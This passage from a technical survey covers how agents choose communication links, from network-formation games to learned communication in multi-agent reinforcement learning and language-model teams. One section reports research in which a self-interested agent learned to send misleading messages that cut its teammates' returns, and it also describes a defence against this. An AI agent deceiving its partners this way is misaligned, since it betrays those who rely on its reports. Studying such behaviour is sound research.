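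Under the one-sided rule, if each outer agent in the four-agent example with δ = 0.5 opens a link to the centre for 0.6 and information flows both ways, an outer agent still earns 0.4, but the centre now earns 1.5 and has no links of its own to cut. The star is then an equilibrium without any payments. This works only because the centre has no costs. If an outer agent had to cover both sides' costs, 1.2 in all, it would lose 0.2 and cut the link. One-sided linking may therefore suit a public data source that can answer requests at almost no cost, but it is a poor model of an agent that has to use its own computation on every request. The empty network also remains an equilibrium, because a first link still costs more than it brings.

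The two rules are the ends of a range. *From bilateral two-way to unilateral one-way flow link-formation* (Olaizola and Valenciano, 2016) combines them in a single model, in which value is not lost over distance, and studies the cases in between.

### The price of anarchy

A common measure of how much agents lose by choosing links for themselves is the price of anarchy. *The Calculation and Simulation of the Price of Anarchy* (Lichter, Griffin and Friesz, 2018) defines it as the ratio between the worst equilibrium and what a central planner could achieve. When outcomes are measured as payoffs, it is convenient to divide the planner's total by the worst stable total, so that 1 means no loss.

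For the four agents at a cost of 0.6, the planner's total is 0.9 and the only stable total is 0, so the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the two, has no finite value. This ratio depends on where we set zero. If each agent also earned 1 from work it does alone, the totals would be 4.9 and 4 and the ratio would be about 1.2, although the agents would still lose 0.9 between them.

The measure also reflects only the worst case. With five agents, δ = 0.5 and a link cost of 0.55, the star yields 2.6 but is unstable. The empty network is stable and yields 0, while a ring of five is also stable and yields 2. The ratio of the star's value to that of the ring, the best stable network, is 1.3 and is called the price of stability. If a designer can choose where the agents start, the price of stability is more informative than the worst-case measure, because agents that start in the ring will stay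 there.

Lichter and colleagues simulated network formation and found that the price of anarchy tended to be rather low. In their model, an agent's payoff depends only on its own links. In the connections model, each link also affects third parties, and agents ignore this effect when they decide, so the price of anarchy may not be as low there.

The effect on third parties can also be negative. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, researchers divide their time equally among their joint projects. An agent with nᵢ > 0 projects receives, for each partner *j*,

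1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ)

The last term represents the benefit of working together intensively. Four researchers earn the most in total when they work in two separate pairs, with each earning 3. But if two researchers from different pairs start a joint project, their payoffs rise to 3.25, while each of their old partners drops from 3 to 2. The total falls from 12 to 10.5. The only stable network is the complete one, in which each earns about 2.33. The agents therefore form too many links, unlike those in the connections model with a link cost of 0.6, who form too few. A similar problem could arise among AI agents with limited computing time, if taking on a new partner slows an agent's replies to its old ones.

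### Networks that never settle

Some payoffs allow no pairwise stable network. Jackson's survey gives an example from Jackson and Watts in which four agents trade goods through the network. More links allow more trade, but the two agents on each link pay for that link even though others also benefit. The table shows how the network changes, starting from two separate pairs.

| Links | Payoffs of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 | Next change |
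|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2 and 3 link, and each gains 1 |
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 13, 8, 8, 13 | 3 cuts its link to 4 and gains 3 |
| 1–2, 2–3 | 11, 6, 11, 0 | 2 cuts its link to 3 and gains 1 |
| 1–2 | 7, 7, 0, 0 | 3 and 4 link, and each gains 7 |

The last change returns the network to the first row, so the network never settles, even though every change benefits the agents that make it. The chain in the second row has the highest total of the four, 42, but agent 3 breaks it to gain 3, and agent 4 loses all of its 13.

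A cycle like this can't occur if we can assign each network a number that rises with every change the agents would make, because the number would have to keep rising around the cycle and still return to its starting value. Such a number exists under the bargaining rule where both sides of a link gain equally, so under that rule a pairwise stable network always exists and every sequence of improvements ends in one.

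Another solution is to let links vary in strength, for example by how much time an agent gives each partner. *On the Existence of Pairwise Stable Weighted Networks* proves that a pairwise stable network then exists under two conditions. Payoffs must not jump when a link's strength changes slightly, and as one link grows stronger, an agent's payoff must not fall and later rise again. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (Fixary, Castera and Laraki, 2026) extends this result to agents with limited time or effort and to links among more than two agents. These results don't cover connections that are either on or off, such as access to a tool. They also don't show that agents who adjust their links step by step will reach a stable network.

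Agents that make occasional mistakes may spend most of their time in inefficient networks, even when an efficient network is stable. Jackson and Watts (2002), in *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks*, model a process in which agents usually make the change they want but, with a small probability, do the reverse. Over time, the process favours networks that are easy to reach and hard to leave by mistake, and in some cases these are inefficient.

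### Whether the messages will be truthful

In the connections model, a link's value depends only on distance. In practice, it also depends on whether the partner tells the truth, which can depend on who else the listener is linked to. Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013) analyse this in *Strategic Information Transmission Networks*.

A small example shows the mechanism. A listener wants to estimate an unknown share θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each agent, including the listener, sees one signal, which is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. If the listener has n honest signals, of which s are 1, its best estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Now suppose a sender wants the listener's estimate to be too high by an amount b, and that both sides' losses grow with the square of the distance from what they want. If the listener trusts the sender, a false report of 1 raises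 the estimate by 1/(n + 2). If that is more than twice b, the lie overshoots so far that the sender prefers the truth. The sender is therefore honest as long as

b ≤ 1/(2(n + 2))

With one sender, the listener has two signals, its own and the sender's, so the limit on b is 1/8 = 0.125. With two honest senders, it has three signals, and the limit falls to 0.1. If each sender has b = 0.11, either would be honest alone, but they can't both be honest. Each report moves the listener's estimate less when the listener already knows more, so a lie no longer overshoots by enough to deter the sender.

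The listener's expected squared error is 1/(6(n + 2)), so the first honest sender reduces it from 1/18 to 1/24. A second honest sender would reduce it further, to 1/30. But the two senders can't both be honest, so the listener does best to trust only one of them. A link to the other is worth nothing, even though that sender's information is just as good. An agent that values each possible partner separately would therefore spend resources on a useless link.

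### Known payoffs and rational choices

The models above assume that agents know what each link is worth. *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability* (2016) relaxes this assumption. In its model, an agent's payoff from a link has a part that depends on the network and a random part, which includes errors in judging the value of another agent's information. Such errors matter most when the true gains are small. In the four-agent star, the centre loses only 0.1 on each link, so it will keep a link if it overestimates the link's value by slightly more than that.

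Falk and Kosfeld (2003), in *It's All About Connections*, ran an experiment in which people formed links under Bala and Goyal's rules. The equilibrium predictions worked well when information flowed only to the person who opened the link, but largely failed when it flowed both ways.

The payoffs in the earlier example suggest two reasons. In the wheel, everyone earns 2.4, while in the star, the centre earns 1.2 and the others earn 3, so people may refuse to be the centre because it seems unfair. But even people who care only about their own earnings would each prefer someone else to pay for the links, and the rules don't determine who that is. The first reason might not apply to software indifferent to fairness, but the second would apply to any group of identical agents.

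People also seem to look less far ahead than some models assume. In experiments cited in Jackson's survey, Pantz and Ziegelmeyer found little evidence that participants looked ahead when forming networks, even in settings designed to encourage it. Short-sighted choice, which pairwise stability assumes, matched their behaviour more closely than forward-looking choice but left a fair amount unexplained. If the agents in the chain of four behaved like these participants, B would probably cut its link to A and set off the collapse.

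## Learned links among agents that share a goal

Self-interested agents build too few or too many links because each ignores what its links do for others. A shared reward removes this conflict of interest, but it often arrives only at the end of a task and doesn't show which links contributed to it.

### What a link is worth to a team

Under a shared reward, a link's value is what it adds to the team's expected return (the total reward over a task), minus its cost:

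value = E[return with the message] − E[return without it] − cost

The cost may be energy or bandwidth or, for language models, the extra text that someone has to pay for.

Suppose a robot has to open one of two doors, and the team gets a reward of 1 if it picks the right one. Without information, the robot guesses and succeeds half the time. Informants A and B both know the right door, and each link to an informant reduces the reward by 0.1. A link to A raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Once the robot hears from A, adding a link to B is worth 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1. Either link alone is worth 0.4, but the two together are worth 0.3 rather than 0.8. The values of links can't simply be added because each link's value depends on which other links exist.

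Conversely, two links can be worth adding only together. Suppose the prize is behind the left door if two coin tosses match and behind the right door if they don't, and that A saw only the first toss and B only the second. Hearing from one of them still leaves the robot guessing, so either link alone is worth −0.1. Both together are worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A team that starts with no links, adds one at a time and keeps only improvements will never find this pair. The four agents with a link cost of 0.6 were stuck in the empty network for the same reason.

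It also matters who decides. Suppose the two informants with identical knowledge each decide alone whether to send, and both follow the same policy, which sends with probability p. The team's expected payoff is then

1 − 0.5(1 − p)² − 0.2p

This peaks at 0.82, when p = 0.8. A scheduler that always picks exactly one sender achieves 0.9. The informants can match the scheduler only if they learn different roles, such as A always sending and B never sending.

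### Gates

Most of the techniques for learning links date from before 2025, and newer systems combine them in various ways. In ATOC, which Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, introduced, each agent has a gate. It works as follows:

1. The agent encodes its observation and its intended action as a list of numbers. Every 15 time steps, the gate reads this list and estimates whether communication would help.
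2. If the gate opens, the agent recruits partners from among the agents it can see, up to a fixed maximum. It takes the nearest first and prefers agents that no one else has recruited.
3. The members of the group send their lists to a shared neural network, which combines them and returns a new list to each member. Each member then chooses its action.

An ATOC agent therefore learns whether to communicate, while a fixed rule determines with whom.

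The gate learns from a critic, a second network that estimates returns during training. For each group, the training algorithm compares the critic's estimate for the actions the agents chose after communicating with its estimate for the actions they would have chosen alone. The average difference corresponds to the first two terms of the value formula, but the algorithm has no term for cost. It rescales the differences from each episode so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and trains the gate to predict the rescaled values. Differences of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 therefore give the same targets as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the gate learns where communication helps most but not whether it helps enough to justify its cost.

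Jiang and Lu tested ATOC on a task in which 50 agents share a reward for pushing a heavy ball to the centre of a field. The agents scored 0.95 on a normalised scale. When the researchers switched off communication without retraining, the score fell to 0.86. Agents trained without communication scored 0.50.

"Return without the message" can mean the return of agents that trained with communication and then lost it, or of agents that never had it. Return with communication was 0.09 higher than in the first case and 0.45 higher than in the second. Jiang and Lu think communication during training makes the environment more stable and teaches agents to infer what others will do, so they still cooperate when the messages stop. An operator who wants to cut links in a running system needs the 0.09 figure, while a designer deciding whether to build them needs the 0.45 figure.

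Communicating with every agent can also be worse than not communicating. In another of Jiang and Lu's tasks, 50 agents spread out over 50 landmarks, and each agent had a separate reward. ATOC agents occupied 92% of the landmarks and agents without communication 22%. CommNet and BiCNet, in which all agents communicate all the time, reached 12% and 16%. Jiang and Lu argue that most messages in a large team come from distant agents and act as noise. In the ball task, however, CommNet and BiCNet scored 0.71 and 0.77, higher than agents without communication, which suggests that the harm depends on the task.

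### Attention is not yet a link

TarMAC lets the receiver weigh messages instead of controlling whether agents send them. As Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, describe it, every agent broadcasts a message with two parts. The signature k encodes what sort of agent the message is for, and the value v contains the content. Each receiver computes a query q from its own state and compares it with every signature. The weight that receiver *j* gives to sender *i* is

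αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qⱼ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of a signature and the sum runs over all agents. The receiver then reads the weighted average of the values. If three messages have scores (the terms inside exp) of 4, 0 and 0, for example, their weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

In one test, four agents searched a picture for coloured shapes, and their shared reward was the proportion of agents on their targets. Agent 4 was looking for blue. When agent 2 passed a blue shape, agent 4 began to attend to agent 2's messages and later reached the shape. The attention weight depends on both the sender's signature and the receiver's query.

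TarMAC's topology is always complete, whatever these weights are. Every message is sent and received, so a low weight does not reduce communication. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that TarMAC is built to receive a message from every other agent, and fills in zeros if one is missing. The formula also never gives a weight of exactly zero.

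A large weight also doesn't mean that a message is valuable. If informants A and B send identical messages, the robot gives each the same weight, but it could lose either one and still choose the same door. To turn attention into links, a system needs another rule that stops some messages before agents send them.

### Requests and schedules

One such rule is to contact only the partners that matter to the agent's decision. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) introduced I2C, in which each agent learns to predict a partner's influence from its own observation. To produce the training data, the algorithm uses a central critic to compute two probability distributions over agent *i*'s actions, one that takes partner *j*'s action into account and one that ignores it. The difference between the two is *j*'s influence on *i*. For a self-driving car at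 a junction, a car about to cross its path has a large influence, and a car two streets away has almost none. After training, the agent uses its own predictions to decide whom to contact, without the critic.

I2C agents therefore learn whom to contact as well as whether to communicate. Influence measures how far a partner's action shifts the agent's choice, but it doesn't account for how much the team gains from the shift or the resources the message uses. A crossing car may have a large influence even if the agent can already see exactly what it will do, and in that case a message from the car adds nothing.

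SchedNet, from *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), was designed for channels that limit how many agents can send at once. Each agent computes a weight from its own observation. A fixed rule uses these weights to select a set number of agents, and each selected agent broadcasts a short message to all the others. An agent can't guarantee its own selection, because that also depends on the others' weights, and it doesn't choose who receives its message.

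Allowing only one sender would solve the problem of the two identical informants, because they could never both send. It would fail in the coin-toss example, where the robot needs both messages. The experiments compared SchedNet with taking turns and with letting everyone send. Taking turns is the more useful comparison because it uses the same number of messages, so it isolates the benefit of choosing the senders well.

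### Learned graphs

A training algorithm can also learn the whole network at once. According to Zhu and colleagues, MAGIC learns a directed graph. A central unit builds the graph and passes on the messages, so the agents never contact each other directly.

CommFormer learns a graph during training and then keeps it fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective*, motivate this with an experiment on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where performance varied widely between predefined networks. They treat the choice of a graph α as an optimisation problem on two levels:

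minimise L_val(φ\*(α), θ\*(α), α) over α, where φ\*(α) and θ\*(α) minimise L_train(φ, θ, α), subject to |α| ≤ S × N²

The loss L is lower when the team does better. The inner problem is to train the agents' networks, with parameters φ and θ, for a given graph. The outer problem is to find the graph whose trained team does best on fresh runs of the task. The constraint limits the number of links, so ten agents with S = 0.4 can have at most 40.

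An exact solution would require training a team for every possible graph. CommFormer instead alternates between small improvements to the agents and to the graph, treating each link during training as continuous rather than on or off. The finished graph acts as a mask on attention. If there is no link from *j* to *i*, the score for *j*'s message is set to −∞, which makes its weight exactly zero. Hu and colleagues report that CommFormer beat strong baselines and came close to methods with unrestricted communication.

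Gradual adjustment can solve the example with the coin tosses, but only from a good starting point. Suppose each informant's message gets through with probability x, and each link lowers the expected payoff by 0.1x. The expected payoff is then 0.5 + 0.5x² − 0.2x, which rises with x only when x is above 0.2. An algorithm that starts with both links at 0.5 will strengthen them until x reaches 1, while one that starts at 0.1 will remove them.

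A fixed graph wastes messages when agents have nothing useful to send. An extended version, presented in *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), adds a gate with which each agent decides, from its current observation, whether to receive information over the links the graph gives it. The paper reports that this version performed about as well as the fixed one while using less communication. It also criticises earlier methods that change links during a task, because any agent might need to reach any other, so the builder must provide a channel between every pair. This objection is strongest where each channel is a physical wire.

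The same paper mentions SMS, which treats communication as a cooperative game and removes channels that make no positive contribution. The Shapley value, a common way to divide the payoff of such a game, averages what each member adds over all the orders in which members could join. In the door example, each identical informant adds 0.4 if it comes first and −0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.3, the value of both links together. A rule that keeps every link with a positive Shapley value would keep both informants, even though the team would get 0.4 from one alone.

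ExpoComm, a 2025 method for large teams, lets agents learn what to send but uses a fixed pattern of links to determine who receives it. It numbers the agents and links each one to those 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead. With 64 agents, each needs six outgoing links instead of 63, and information can reach any agent in at most six steps.

### Teams of language models

Language-model agents exchange text, so the amount sent over a link is easy to measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Three early systems treated a team as a graph that an algorithm could improve. GPTSwarm optimised the connections between agents, G-Designer used a neural network to design a topology for each task, and AgentPrune removed links it judged redundant. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* points out that methods which design a topology for each task usually fix it before the agents start, so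 the links can't change if something unexpected happens during the work.

That paper proposes ACTS, which lets the links change between rounds. The language models themselves stay as they are and don't pick partners. A small trained network attached to each agent does this instead. In each round, it selects one of six modes:

- off: the agent does nothing;
- solo: the agent answers alone, without links;
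- broadcast: it sends its answer to all available agents;
- receive: it takes in the answers of all available agents;
- selective broadcast: it sends only to partners with above-average scores;
- selective receive: it takes in answers only from partners with above-average scores.

Agents that choose "off" or "solo" drop out of later communication. Candidates' scores are attention weights computed from each agent's role and current state. An agent selects the candidates that score above the average, so its number of partners depends on how the scores are distributed. If four candidates score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.25 and the agent selects the first two. If they score 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it selects only the first.

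To compute these scores, an agent needs the current state of every candidate, including those it then rejects. All available agents therefore exchange some information before ACTS selects any link. This exchange resembles the hidden complete network that Hu and colleagues criticise, although short lists of numbers take far fewer resources to exchange than text.

The experiments hardly test the rule for picking partners, because every team had only three agents. With two candidates, only one can score above the average, so a selective mode picks that one unless the two tie. With one candidate left, its score equals the average, so the mode picks no one. However, the paper describes an agent sending a selective message after another has gone solo, so the software may not follow the published rule exactly. Testing whether a variable number of partners helps would require larger teams.

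ACTS trains its agents on a shared reward, which is the score for the final answer minus a penalty for tokens. A central network estimates the team's return as a weighted sum of the agents' own estimates. Since no weight is negative, the sum is highest when each agent chooses the mode it estimates to be best. But within a round, an agent's choice changes such a sum by the same amount whatever the others choose. Informant A's message adds 0.4 if B is silent and subtracts 0.1 if B also sends, and no weighted sum can represent both effects. The agents can still reach the best outcome if they have learned different roles.

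The table shows the average accuracy on nine sets of test questions with two language models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also shows how many tokens GPT-OSS-120B used per question on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions.

| Method | What sets the links | Accuracy, GPT-OSS | Accuracy, DeepSeek | Tokens, HotpotQA | Tokens, HLE |
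|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | No links | 57.8% | 56.8% | 5,800 | 4,500 |
| LLM-Debate | Designer | 59.0% | 54.9% | 14,100 | 12,300 |
| LangGraph | Designer | 65.0% | 61.3% | 16,400 | 14,000 |
| G-Designer | Controller, before the start | 62.6% | 62.5% | 12,500 | 10,800 |
| Agent Q-Mix | Each agent's network | 71.8% | 63.2% | 8,700 | 7,900 |
| ACTS | Each agent's network | 75.0% | 69.4% | 7,100 | 6,400 |

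ACTS was the most accurate on average with both models and used fewer tokens than any other team. On HotpotQA, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 20% to 46.7% while using about a fifth more tokens than the model alone. On HLE, it used 42% more tokens and raised accuracy from 42.4% to 43.2%, or two more correct answers out of 250. The links clearly justified the extra tokens on HotpotQA, but probably not on HLE. DeepSeek's agents adapted somewhat to this difference, choosing "off" in 4.2% of rounds on HotpotQA and 21.3% on HLE.

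Some of these differences come from very few questions. Three of the nine sets have only 30 questions each, and with GPT-OSS-120B, ACTS beat Agent Q-Mix by one question on each of the three. The average gives each of these sets the same weight as HotpotQA, which has 740 questions.

The best evidence that choosing partners matters comes from a variant with fixed partners for each role. Its accuracy was 2.5 points lower with GPT-OSS-120B and 3.3 points lower with DeepSeek, and it used more tokens. Another variant replaced the central network with the one from Agent Q-Mix but kept the new way of picking partners. Its average accuracy matched Agent Q-Mix's to two decimal places with both models, but its token use differed. The identical accuracy would be a surprising coincidence, so that comparison needs independent confirmation.

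### Measuring the value of a link directly

The methods so far estimate a link's value in advance or learn it from many tasks. When the agents are software, one can also add the link, run the task again and compare the scores. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a system called SPLICE that does this, described in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their example, one agent books a flight with a stop in a third country, but the agent that checks visa rules never learns of the stop, so the itinerary omits a transit visa.

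SPLICE first lets the team finish. It then predicts which answers have the most room for improvement, adds one link where it expects a message to change the final answer, and reruns the agents affected. A trained model compares the two runs and estimates the probability p_b that the new answer is better and the probability p_h that it is worse. If r is the predicted score of the original answer, SPLICE adopts the new answer when

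p_b(1 − r) − p_h·r > 0

Suppose p_b = 0.5 and p_h = 0.2. If the original answer has a predicted score of 0.4, the result is 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22, and SPLICE adopts the new answer. If the predicted score is 0.8, the result is 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06, and SPLICE keeps the original because a higher score can drop further.

Useful missing links were rare. Of 28,560 candidate links, only 613, or 2.1%, delivered a fact that the receiver lacked and then used. On 535 training questions that require web tools, a randomly chosen extra link improved 44 answers and worsened 52. Before the final check, the links SPLICE chose improved 70 answers and worsened 45, which is still a high rate of harm.

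On the test questions for web tools, SPLICE raised the average score from 0.635 to 0.686 at 1.44 times the original cost. When Gong and colleagues reran the same agents without messages but kept the final check, the score still rose to 0.667, so more than half of the gain did not come from the links. Measuring a link's value fairly therefore requires giving the team without the link the same number of attempts.

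SPLICE also improved teams that already had an optimised network. On the web-tool questions, it raised a G-Designer team's score from 0.400 to 0.443 and an AgentPrune team's from 0.418 to 0.471. Part of this gain may again come from the second attempt, but the results are consistent with a network fixed before the run omitting links that some questions need.

### How strategic these choices are

Many learned links count as assigned under the four grades defined earlier, because the agents don't choose them. The table shows the highest grade that the evidence supports for each system.

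| System | What determines the link | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| TarMAC, ExpoComm | The designer's fixed pattern | Assigned |
| MAGIC, CommFormer's graph, G-Designer | A learned graph for the team | Assigned |
| SPLICE | A program outside the team | Assigned |
| SchedNet | The agents' weights and a fixed limit | Payoff-responsive |
| ATOC, I2C, CommFormer's added gate | Each agent's trained network | Payoff-responsive |
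| Agent Q-Mix, ACTS | Each agent's trained network | Payoff-responsive |

Training shapes these choices according to the reward, but the trained network can respond only to payoff differences that show up in its inputs, so the payoff-responsive grade holds only for those differences. ATOC agents communicate more in crowded areas, where collisions are likely, and less once they have occupied most of the landmarks. But if the penalty for sending a message doubled after training, an ATOC gate's inputs would not show the change. The gate would open as often as before, and its choice would count as biased with respect to that change.

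None of these experiments shows a strategic choice. In the door example, an experimenter could test for one by telling the robot, before A sends anything, that A's sensor has failed and B's still works. A strategic robot would switch to B at once. Most of the trained networks described here have no input for such an announcement, so they could switch only after A's messages got worse.

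## Learned links among agents with conflicting interests

When each agent trains on its own reward, a link's value can differ between sender and receiver. A sender gains only if the receiver's response helps the sender, so it may earn more reward by staying silent or misleading the receiver, and a receiver may earn more by refusing the link.

For example, a prize of 1 is behind one of two doors. Agent A knows which door and always opens it. Agent B doesn't know which door it is. If both agents open the right door, they split the prize.

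| A's message | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, which B believes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None, so B guesses | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A lie, which B believes | 1 | 0 |
| A lie, which B reverses | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total reward is 1 in every row, so the message would make no difference if A and B shared the reward. With separate rewards, A does best by lying as long as B believes the lie. But if B learns that A always lies, B opens the other door, and A does no better than by telling the truth. A is therefore better off staying silent when the receiver learns.

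### When silence pays

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, introduced IC3Net, which changes CommNet in two ways: each agent trains on its own reward, and each has a gate. At every time step, the gate reads the agent's hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has observed, and decides whether to send it in the next step. Agent *j* then receives

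cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) · C · Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖhₖ

where J is the number of agents, hₖ is agent *k*'s hidden state, gₖ is 1 if its gate is open and 0 if not, and C is a learned matrix. An open gate sends to everyone, so an agent can't inform its allies without also informing its opponents. Receivers can't decline.

In the main test, predators search a grid for a prey that never moves. Each predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey. It then receives a reward per step, where n is the number of predators at the prey: 0.05n in the cooperative version, 0.05 in the mixed version and 0.05/n in the competitive version. When a second predator arrives, the first one's reward doubles in the cooperative version, stays the same in the mixed version and halves in the competitive version. To see what the gates learned, Singh and colleagues also gave the prey a gate and rewarded it with 0.05 for every step before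 a predator reached it.

The predators' gates were open almost all the time in the cooperative version, part of the time in the mixed version, and rarely in the competitive version. Competing predators communicated while searching for the prey, when shared information helps them explore faster, and stopped once they had reached it. The prey learned to stay silent in all three versions. This took longest in the cooperative version, because the prey shared its network with the predators and training was pushing that network towards open gates.

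A competing predator closes its gate in response to changes in its own payoff from communicating. The prey's silence may be strategic, but nobody tested whether the prey's gate would react if the predators' incentives changed after training.

On the largest grid, IC3Net's predators finished in 52.4 steps on average, compared with 76.5 for CommNet's and 75.0 for predators with individual rewards but no communication. The gap between IC3Net and CommNet cannot be credited to the gate alone, because CommNet also lacks individual rewards. In a traffic task, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3% of medium-difficulty runs even when Singh and colleagues fixed every gate open, compared with 54.3% for CommNet. *When to Communicate* (2026) reports that IC3Net's communication was unstable during training, so a gate's behavior at one point may differ from what it eventually learns.

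### When misleading messages pay

IC3Net's agents send the same hidden state that they use to choose their actions, so the gate lets them withhold information but not compose a separate, false message. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) studies agents that learn what to send but do not choose their links, since any two agents within a fixed distance can communicate.

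The researchers first trained a cooperative team. They then replaced one member with an agent that trained only on its own reward, while the rest of the team stopped learning. Finally, they let the team train again alongside the new agent. In two tasks, six agents earned rewards for being the first to visit each cell, either across the whole grid or only in its right half. In the third task, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking one another. The table shows the average return per agent, first for the team and then for the self-interested agent.

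| Condition | Whole grid | Right half | Own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team alone | 67.1 / – | 52.9 / – | 29.1 / – |
| Self-interested agent can't communicate | 58.6 / 45.5 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 28.0 / 17.8 |
| It communicates, and the team can't learn | 45.6 / 103.7 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 8.9 / 37.7 |
| It communicates, and the team has retrained | 60.8 / 32.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Communication more than doubled the self-interested agent's return in every task but lowered the other agents' return. Unlike the lie about the doors, these messages also reduced the total return. On the whole grid, the total for six agents fell from about 403 before the replacement to 332 after it. In the task with separate goals, the total for 16 agents fell from about 466 to 171.

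To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. The cooperative agents' messages matched what they had observed, while the self-interested agent's messages misrepresented the cells it had covered. Its teammates still interpreted messages in the old code, and their estimates of which cells were covered became wrong. The mismatch alone would not have shown that the messages were misleading, because the agent could have invented a new code.

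The agent was indifferent to the others' rewards but was not programmed to deceive them. It gained from false messages because the agents competed for the same cells or paths. In a version without competition, communication made no difference to its return.

After retraining, the team recovered most of its losses, and the self-interested agent then earned less than an agent that couldn't communicate. That comparison is not quite fair, because the team had never adapted to the non-communicating agent. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave open what happens if both sides keep learning.

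The manipulator had an unusual advantage in training because the algorithm had access to its teammates' networks. The algorithm used this access to trace how each message changed the teammates' actions and how those actions changed the manipulator's reward. An agent from another company would normally have to learn these effects by trial and error.

Retraining takes time, so a receiver may need a defence that works immediately. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes that agents compare a sender's messages with its observed actions and ignore the messages if the two don't match. This method can't expose a lie about something the receiver can't observe.

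### How much sorting cooperation needs

A receiver that ignores a sender has in effect cut the link. Agents can also protect themselves earlier, by choosing whom to deal with. Most research on such partner selection uses the prisoner's dilemma. The links in these studies carry moves in a game rather than messages, but an agent choosing whom to exchange favours or information with faces a similar problem.

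Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Half the population cooperates. With probability r, an agent meets a partner of its own type, and otherwise it meets a random one. It therefore meets its own type with probability r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2, and the expected payoffs are

cooperator: 3(1 + r)/2 = 1.5 + 1.5r

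defector: 5(1 − r)/2 + (1 + r)/2 = 3 − 2r

Cooperation earns more only if 3.5r > 1.5, that is, if r exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

If a share x of the population cooperates, the threshold becomes (1 + x)/(3 + x). It rises from 1/3 when cooperators are rare to 1/2 when almost everyone cooperates, because defectors that meet random partners earn more when there are more cooperators. If r stays at 0.4, cooperators earn more than defectors only while they make up less than a third of the population, so cooperation would stop spreading at that point.

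Defectors also prefer cooperators as partners, so free choice doesn't automatically sort agents this way. The result depends on whether agents can refuse a game. Suppose half the agents in a large population cooperate, everyone knows which ones do, and each agent starts one game per round. The table shows the average payoffs per round.

| Rule | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners | 3 from 2 games | 6 from 2 games |
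| Free choice, no refusal | 6 from 3 games | 5 from 1 game |
| Free choice, with refusal | 6 from 2 games | 2 from 2 games |

If agents cannot refuse requests, everyone picks a cooperator, so each cooperator receives two requests on average, one of them from a defector. Cooperators earn an average of 2 per game and defectors earn 5, but cooperators play three times as often and finish with 6 to the defectors' 5. They lose this advantage if each game uses computing time worth 1, which leaves cooperators with 3 and defectors with 4. If agents can refuse, cooperators turn defectors away, and defectors have to play each other. Cooperators then do better however much computing time each game uses.

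### Learning to pick cooperators

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let agents choose their partners freely, and the chosen agents could not refuse. In each round, every agent picked another agent and played one game with it, for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent saw only the others' latest moves. It used one neural network to pick partners and another to choose its moves, and both learned only from the agent's own payoffs. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) still uses separate networks for the two decisions.

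With only one past move to go on, an agent can follow four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move (tit-for-tat), or do the opposite. Over 14 runs, the agents went through four phases:

1. For about 2,500 training episodes, they could not yet pick partners well, and they learned to defect.
2. They then learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, and exploited them.
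3. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. Exploitation became less profitable, and mutual cooperation overtook it at about episode 10,000. By then, 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their last game.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common rule.

Agents with random partners learned to defect and never stopped, which is good evidence that partner selection caused the cooperation in this setting. But partner selection helped exploiters at first, so a researcher who ended training after 4,000 episodes would have concluded that it encourages exploitation.

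Tit-for-tat also lowered the payoffs of agents that followed it. Other agents saw an agent's move but not the reason for it, so one that defected to punish a defector looked like a defector itself in the next round. Agents that always cooperated therefore earned the most in the third phase, although they depended on the tit-for-tat agents to keep defectors in check.

### Adding reputation and punishment

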